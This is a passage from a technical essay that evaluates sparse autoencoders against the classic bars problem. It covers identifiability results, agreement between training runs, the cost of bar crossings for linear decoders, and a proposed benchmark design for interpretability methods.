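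That advice is sensible, but true features can exist even when autoencoders of different sizes disagree. The six causes in the example are known, and a wide autoencoder can still lower its training loss by replacing them, as it can with bars.

### A theorem about pairs of autoencoders

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello give conditions under which two runs should agree. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

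They first prove that agreement on the dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement on the latents. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane satisfy $w_1+w_2+w_3=0$, so the input $w_1+w_2$ equals $-w_3$. If latents can be negative, one encoder can use the first two latents and another only the third, and both reconstruct the input perfectly.

Their positive result requires four things of both autoencoders:

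- The reconstruction error is small on almost every input.
- Latents that the data use are sufficiently distinct. For any two typical inputs, take all the latents active on either one. Every code $z$ that uses only those latents must satisfy $(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$.
- The latents occur in varied combinations. For every latent, two inputs sometimes have that latent in common and no other. For every pair, one latent sometimes appears in one input and the other in a second input that shares no latents with the first.
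- Within each combination, the strengths vary continuously.

Under these conditions, the dictionaries and codes differ by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The second condition excludes the three directions because the code $(1,1,1)$ reconstructs to a vector of length zero. Ordinary on-off bars do not meet the last condition.

Separate latents for nested features fail the third condition. Any two inputs with a labrador also share "dog", so they never have only "labrador" in common. An autoencoder that has absorbed "dog" into "labrador" doesn't have this problem. The theorem can therefore exclude the right dictionary and allow a wrong one. If the true features also met all the conditions, with the same number active at a time, the learned latents would have to match them. Nobody knows whether a language model's features meet these requirements.

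Nelson and colleagues changed TopK in three stages to meet the conditions better. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty on latents that are too similar, and replaced the single-pass encoder with a five-step one in which latents can influence one another. They then compared runs with different seeds. Dictionary agreement below is the average cosine between matched latents. Code agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

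| Version | Dictionary, artificial data | Code, artificial data | Dictionary, Pythia-160M | Code, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Similarity penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On independent artificial features, separate runs of the final version agreed almost perfectly. Half of the feature values in these data are negative, which put ordinary TopK at a disadvantage. On Pythia, the final version had the lowest agreement of the four, even though it reconstructed the activations best. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations don't meet the theorem's conditions. The remaining error, about 15% of the squared length of an activation, is also far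 from the limit in which the theorem guarantees agreement.

### Why two runs can agree on a wrong latent

In the bars tests, researchers also repeated training many times, but they scored every run against the known bars. Two runs that both found all ten bars had to agree with each other. We don't know the true causes in a language model, so we can only measure whether the runs agree.

For some methods, comparing runs would have been a useful substitute for knowing the true causes. When maximal causes analysis failed, it usually merged two bars into one unit, and which two seemed to depend on the run. If every pair was equally likely, two failed runs would merge the same pair only once in 45 times. Someone who knew nothing about the bars could have kept the units that recurred across runs and discarded the rest.

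Comparing runs reveals only random mistakes. On every large sample of bars, PCA's first component is overall brightness, which isn't a bar. Absorption is similar, because it lowers the training loss and so training favours it in every run. Agreement can even favour the weaker method. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the plain L1 autoencoder had almost no unstable latents. On SynthSAEBench with 4,096 latents, it had the worst recovery of all the methods tested. The two results come from different data, but they are a good reason not to choose an architecture by stability alone.

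Disagreement between runs can make correct latents look wrong. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents must leave out most of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features, so two runs could learn only true features and still learn different ones. Nelson and colleagues argue that two different candidate mechanisms can't both be correct, but this holds only if each is a complete description rather than a partial list. The 30% overlap on Llama therefore doesn't mean that the other 70% of latents are wrong.

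## Where a trained network differs from the bars problem

A language model differs from a set of bars images in other ways besides lacking known causes. The table compares the main test cases. Causes per dimension is the number of listed causes divided by the number of pixels or activation values.

| | Independent causes? | How causes combine | Causes per dimension | Number known? | Values | Who fixed the right answer |
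|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bars, 8 by 8 | Yes | A pixel is on if any of its bars is | 0.25 | Yes | On or off | The experimenter |
| Conjecture's data, 2022 | No | Sum | 2 | Yes | Graded | The experimenter |
| SynthSAEBench | No | Sum | 21 | Yes | Graded | The experimenter |
| O43 | Only without nesting | Sum | 4 | Yes | Graded | The experimenter |
| Othello network | No | Unknown, partly linear | 0.25 | For the board only | On or off for the board | The rules of the game and a researcher's list |
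| Language model | No | Unknown, partly linear | Unknown | No | Unknown | Nobody |

The data generally become more like a language model's activations further down the table, but the right answer becomes less certain. The Othello network is the closest case to a language model and the first in which a low score might mean the researchers listed the wrong variables.

Unlike the bars, a language model's features are probably not independent, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as one reason classical ICA may not suit network activations. The review also cites a 2026 study by Liu and Han in which ICA performed about as well as sparse autoencoders. Because the model's true features are unknown, however, this result doesn't show that either method found them.

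The figure of 0.25 for bars understates the crowding, because the bar patterns span slightly fewer dimensions than there are bars. The crowding is still far less than people expect in a language model.

Even with artificial data, the experimenter's list of features may not be the only right answer. A comment on the forum post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* points out that two features span a plane, which has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and claims that the autoencoder's training data contain no information about which pair the experimenter chose. This claim is too strong for independent bars, whose images contain enough information to identify them. But an experimenter who makes features depend on one another can unknowingly remove this information, and then mark an autoencoder wrong for learning different axes.

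### What a crossing costs a linear decoder

The rule of combination has a more direct effect. Suppose that an 8 by 8 image contains one horizontal and one vertical bar. Together they light 15 pixels, because they share one. A sparse autoencoder has a linear decoder, so if its atoms are the two bars, it must reconstruct the image as $a$ times the horizontal bar plus $b$ times the vertical one. The squared error is

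$$E = 7(1-a)^2+7(1-b)^2+(1-a-b)^2,$$

where the last term comes from the shared pixel. With $a=b=1$, the decoder predicts a brightness of 2 there and the error is 1. The best choice is $a=b=8/9$, which gives

$$E = \frac{14}{81}+\frac{49}{81}=\frac{7}{9}.$$

Even with the right atoms and the best possible coefficients, the decoder makes the bars slightly too dark and the crossing much too bright.

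An extra latent can remove this error. Its decoder vector is −1 at the crossing pixel and zero everywhere else, so it subtracts the surplus when both bars are present. In general, a pixel in row $a$ and column $b$ has the value

$$x_{ab}=r_a+c_b-r_ac_b,$$

and the extra latent supplies the product $r_ac_b$. There are 64 possible crossings, so 16 latents for bars and 64 for crossings can together reconstruct the images without error.

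A standard encoder can compute these latents. For a bar, it adds up the eight pixels, subtracts 7 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 if the whole bar is lit and 0 otherwise. For a crossing, it adds up the other 14 pixels of the row and column and subtracts 13. This gives the right value unless an image contains enough bars to fill those 14 pixels by accident, which almost never happens.

The extra latents also lower the training loss unless the sparsity penalty is large. With decoder vectors of length 1, using the crossing latent lowers the loss on this image for any L1 coefficient below about 0.95. Images in the data set have one crossing on average, and a reconstruction that uses every bar at full strength but no crossing latents leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained.

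An autoencoder with 80 latents could therefore recover every bar, reconstruct the images almost perfectly and still have 64 latents that match no bar. A score that penalises unmatched latents would be lower because of these 64, even though they help describe the images correctly. With only 16 latents, the autoencoder has none left to represent crossings, and the resulting error may distort the bars it learns, as it did for most versions of NMF. In both cases, the autoencoder scores worse because of a nonlinearity that its model of activations excludes.

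When bars are added, so that a crossing has a brightness of 2, coefficients of 1 reconstruct the image exactly, and a separate latent for the crossing would not improve the reconstruction. Added bars are therefore the fairer test of whether an autoencoder finds causes when its assumptions hold. Overlapping bars are still useful for testing what it does when causes don't combine by addition, because a real network may represent some combinations of features by something other than their sum.

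### Causes of the data and variables in the network

The bars are causes of the data. People who use sparse autoencoders on a language model usually want to find the variables the network computes with, which may differ from the causes of the data.

In a thought experiment from an online forum, a network draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers process the request and summarise it in fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The later layers draw the animal from those numbers alone. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider one might find "fat giraffe". These latents would describe the activations well, since each request activates very few of them. But the later layers contain no separate procedure for giraffes. Given suitable values for the fifty numbers, they could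 draw a unicorn even if the network had never encountered one.

The fifty numbers are useful to the network because they can vary in any combination, so a few of them can describe a huge range of animals. But they are not sparse, since every animal has a size and a degree of furriness. A penalty on activity therefore favours the list of animals over the fifty numbers used to draw them.

One reply in the same discussion was that a language model does many tasks but only a few at a time. A variable for the height of an animal is irrelevant to a passage of Latin grammar, so it is inactive most of the time, even if the network uses it for every animal. An autoencoder also has a limited number of latents for all these tasks, and it may do better to use fifty for the variables that describe animals than a thousand for separate species. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the number of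 latents, because a larger dictionary has more room for separate species.

The difference between causes and variables also arises with bars. Consider a small network that receives standard 8 by 8 images and must report only whether any horizontal bar is present. The answer is yes for about 66% of images. No weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold can compute this answer. Reordering the rows or columns never changes the answer, so if some set of weights worked, the average of those weights over all reorderings would work too. That average gives every pixel the same weight, so a single row gets the same total as a single column, even though the answer is yes only for the row.

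The network therefore needs a hidden layer, and at least two designs would work:

- **Bright rows.** There is one unit per row, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_b x_{ab}-7)$. It is 1 if the whole row is lit and 0 otherwise. The network answers yes if any unit is on.
- **Dark columns.** There is one unit per column, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\sum_a x_{ab})$. It is 1 if the whole column is dark and 0 otherwise. A horizontal bar lights a pixel in every column, so the network answers yes if every unit is off.

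The two networks produce the same output for every possible image, but their hidden units have almost nothing in common. The bright-row network has a unit for each horizontal bar and none for the vertical bars. The dark-column network has no unit that represents a horizontal bar, even though its output is only about horizontal bars. An autoencoder that described either hidden layer perfectly would fail a test that required it to find all 16 bars.

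An autoencoder might not find the dark-column units either. If an image contains one vertical bar and no horizontal ones, seven of the eight units are on. With one latent per unit, the activations add up to 7. If one latent instead represents all eight units and another subtracts the missing one, the activations add up to only $\sqrt8+1\approx3.8$. The L1 penalty therefore favours the second code, which would look like a sparse record of the vertical bars, even though the network uses the same activity to check for horizontal ones.

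An experimenter couldn't detect this from the latents alone, but could by intervening on them. Switching on one dark-column unit while a horizontal bar was present would make the network wrongly output "no". In the bright-row network, switching on one unit would make it output "yes" for a blank image.

### Why training might make causes add up

The comparison so far has mostly weakened the analogy with the bars problem, but there is also a theoretical case for it. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) write the data as $x=g(z)$, where $z$ lists the causes and $g$ is the process that turns them into data. A network then maps the data to activations $y=f(x)$. Both $g$ and $f$ can be highly nonlinear, but they argue that training can make the combined map $f(g(z))$ linear, so that the causes add up in the activations even though they don't in the data.

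For standard bars, $g$ is the rule that a pixel is on if any bar containing it is on. An autoencoder trained directly on the images has to account for the pixels where bars cross, because the image there is not the sum of the bars. If a network first learned to detect the bars, its hidden layer might represent a row and a column together as the sum of their separate representations. An autoencoder trained on that layer would then not have to account for crossings.

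Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with an image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. In a vision network, the activations for the first two images roughly add up to those for the third. Across ten such examples, the network's activations were clearly more additive than the baseline, but the pixels were not. Ten examples are few, but they are the right kind of evidence because they compare the same combinations before and after the network processes them.

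The argument for linearity rests on a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues about networks trained to classify their inputs. Under assumptions about how the classes relate to the causes, $f(g(z))$ is linear if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, then explains how sparse coding could separate the causes even if they outnumber the dimensions.

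These two steps don't fully fit together, because the theorem assumes as many dimensions as causes, while sparse coding is needed mainly when there are more causes than dimensions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that the theorem places the causes on a sphere, where they are usually dense, while sparse coding needs them to be sparse. A plain sum also leaves out which causes belong together, so "blue triangle and red square" would have the same representation as "red triangle and blue square". Bars don't raise this last problem because a bar has no properties to attach to it.

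Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, partly close the gap. They let $n'$ be the number of independent combinations of causes on which the labels depend. If the network has at least $n'$ dimensions and reaches the lowest possible loss, its activations are

$$h(z)=Az+\nu(z).$$

The linear part, described by the matrix $A$, determines the output. The remainder $\nu(z)$ does not affect the output and can take any form. If the network has fewer than $n'$ dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In an experiment with $n'=8$, a nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one at widths of 2, 4 and 6, and the two did equally well at widths of 8 or more.

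The theorem therefore allows more causes than dimensions, but only if the labels depend on few enough combinations of the causes to fit in the network's activations. A language model predicts which of tens of thousands of tokens comes next, and it is unclear whether it meets this condition.

Recovering single causes from $Az$ also requires that no two different sparse combinations of causes produce the same value of $Az$. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a sparse method trained on the true causes recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without labels reached an MCC of about 0.86 when only one cause was active at a time, and did worse when more were active. So learning the dictionary can be hard even when the theory guarantees that $Az$ contains the information needed to recover the causes.

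The horizontal-bar task fails this condition. Suppose the label is noisy, and the log-odds of a yes rise in proportion to the number of horizontal bars. Then $n'$ is 1, and the theorem implies only that the part of the activations that affects the output tracks this number. Any single horizontal bar gives the same value as any other, and vertical bars do not change it. If an autoencoder found all 16 bars in such a network, most of that information would have to come from $\nu(z)$, the part that does not affect the output.

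Language models have an advantage over small classifiers as targets for interpretability. Predicting text depends on far more about the input than a yes-or-no answer does, so training constrains more of the representation. But training still doesn't guarantee that the causes people have in mind exist. Zhou and Klindt call the existence of a true sparse process behind real data "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle".

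### What each encoder assumes about concepts

Even if a network represents its variables clearly, a particular autoencoder may be unable to find them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the encoder determines which concepts an autoencoder can find. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can represent a concept cleanly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. TopK keeps only the most active latents, which gives them more flexible boundaries based mainly on direction, but it keeps the same number for every input.

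Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In a two-dimensional example, some clusters lay close to the origin and others farther out, and no straight line could separate certain inner clusters from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had latents that reached an F1 of 1 for a separable cluster, but none that exceeded 0.5 for an inseparable one. More training or better sparsity settings wouldn't help, because no choice of weights lets a single latent separate such a cluster from the others.

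A second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions. One cluster varied along 6 dimensions and another along 126, with the other three in between. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the number of dimensions along which that cluster varied, so a number of active latents that suits a simple concept is too small for a complex one.

Their own method, SpaDE, compares an input with a set of learned reference points and activates latents according to distance. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1 for both clusters in the first experiment, for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial version of English, and for some image classes in a vision network. This is good evidence that the other autoencoders' lower scores came partly from their encoders.

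The standard bars problem would not have revealed either failure. Bars satisfy the assumption behind ReLU in almost every image. Each bar is also a single fixed pattern, so all the causes have the same number of dimensions. A ReLU autoencoder could pass the bars test and still miss the circle in which a language model represents the weekdays.

But the cluster experiments leave out the overlapping causes that made the bars problem difficult. Their concepts are mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, so each input belongs to exactly one cluster. That is closer to Rumelhart and Zipser's earlier task, with one line per image, than to Földiák's. A method based on distances to reference points can succeed on exclusive clusters by giving each cluster its own points. On bars, it might similarly learn a separate point for every common combination of bars. How well SpaDE handles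 overlapping causes is therefore an open question.

Klindt and colleagues mostly consider causes that occur together and add up, while Hindupur and colleagues consider alternatives that exclude one another. Language contains both. A text can be about cooking and in French, but a token naming a day of the week can't name both Monday and Tuesday. A bars test is relevant to causes that occur together, but a second test would be needed alongside it for alternatives that exclude one another.

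### A bars test for sparse autoencoders

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from training a modern ReLU, TopK or similar sparse autoencoder on images of superimposed bars. Several related methods have been tested on such images. In *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022), three sparse coding algorithms learned the correct dictionary from noisy added bars. *Evolutionary Variational Optimization of Generative Models* (2020) reports accurate recovery with models for both added and overlapping bars. These methods search for a good code for each image, so their success is only weak evidence about how a single-pass encoder would perform.

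*Direct Evolutionary Optimization of Variational Autoencoders With Binary Latents* (Guiraud, Drefs and Lücke, 2020) reports the closest experiment with an autoencoder. It used 500 images of 4 by 4 pixels, each made by adding together some of eight possible bars and a little noise. Of ten runs, the one with the best training objective recovered all eight bars. In a second test, certain pairs of bars rarely appeared together, and the best run also learned which pairs these were. But this method has no encoder network either. It finds codes for each image with an evolutionary search that keeps and mutates the best candidates.

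Other experiments change the task. *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis* (2018) used images with exactly one bar each, so bars never overlapped. *Compositional Factorization of Visual Scenes with Convolutional Sparse Coding and Resonator Networks* (2024) placed bars at random positions but represented them with only two patterns, one vertical and one horizontal, which could be shifted around the image.

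Two small open-source projects show that a proper test would take little computing time. cybertronai's *Bars problem for RBM training* uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to assign high probability to its training data. On eight overlapping bars in a 4 by 4 grid, a network with eight hidden units found all eight bars in only two of ten runs, and at least seven bars in eight of the ten. A single run with 16 hidden units found all eight. Training took one to three seconds on a laptop.

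The other project, cybertronai's *lococode-ica*, trained an L1-penalised autoencoder on mixtures of eight independent sources. Its average distance from the true mixing was 0.12, where 0 is perfect. A standard ICA algorithm scored 0.02 and PCA 0.42. Unlike a modern sparse autoencoder, this one has no ReLU and only as many latents as sources. The project lists noisy bars as an experiment still to do.

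A useful test would train autoencoders on two versions of the same bar images, one in which brightness adds up where bars cross and one in which it doesn't. Any difference in the results would then come from the crossings alone. Using autoencoders with 16, 32 and 128 latents would show whether spare capacity helps. If the calculation above is right, those with 128 latents should learn many crossings when brightness doesn't add up and none when it does.

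The scores should measure how well the latents match the bars one-to-one, whether the right latent responds to each bar, how many active latents match no bar, and what share of runs find every bar. Each score reveals failures that another misses. The experimenter should also choose the sparsity settings on one version of the task and keep them for the others, since someone studying a language model has no known answer to tune them against.

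**Fewer dimensions.** The experimenter could imitate superposition by multiplying each image by a fixed random matrix with fewer rows than the image has pixels. A 32 by 32 grid has 64 bars, and if each appears with probability 1/32, an average image still contains two. Projecting these images into 16 dimensions gives four causes per dimension, as in O43. If the bars combine by addition, the projected image is still an exact sum of projected bars, so the test changes the number of causes per dimension without changing how they combine. The experimenter should also run a search that starts with the true projected bars alongside the autoencoders. If the search fails too, the projection may have removed too much information for any method to succeed.

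The next step is to correlate two bars by making one column depend on one row. On the 8 by 8 grid, the probability of column 2 when row 3 is present could rise in steps from 1/8 to 1, while each bar still appears in 1/8 of images. Keeping the frequencies fixed avoids the problem in Plascencia's experiment, where nested features also became rarer. When the probability reaches 1, the two bars always appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no method that learns only by reconstruction can then reliably separate them, so a single latent for the pair should count as correct. The interesting result is the probability at which the autoencoder starts to merge them. A separate version should test for absorption by letting column 2 appear only with row 3.

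The three partly frozen autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues used as controls on Gemma would also work on the bars problem. Bars allow another control, which is to shuffle each pixel's values across the images. Every pixel is then on as often as before, but the bars are gone. If a score, such as a rating of automated descriptions of what activates a latent, stays high on the shuffled images, it doesn't measure whether the autoencoder found bars.

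All of these versions still apply the autoencoder to data the experimenter made. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* warns that gaps remain between such data and the activations of practical networks. The experimenter should therefore also train a small network with a hidden layer of perhaps eight units to detect each of the 16 bars in images where bars overlap, then train autoencoders on that layer.

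Before doing so, the experimenter can check Klindt and colleagues' prediction. Once the activations for a blank image are subtracted from each response, the activations for an image containing both row 3 and column 2 should equal the sum of the activations for each bar alone. If they do, the network has removed the nonlinearity, and latents for crossings should disappear. Otherwise, an autoencoder may need extra latents for some pairs, and it would be a mistake to count these as errors.

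A second network would output only whether any horizontal bar is present. The experimenter should change one latent at a time and measure the effect on that output, rather than score the autoencoder against the list of bars. The experimenter should also run the same autoencoders on an untrained copy of each network. If they find just as many bars there, finding the bars in the trained network is no evidence that it learned to use them.
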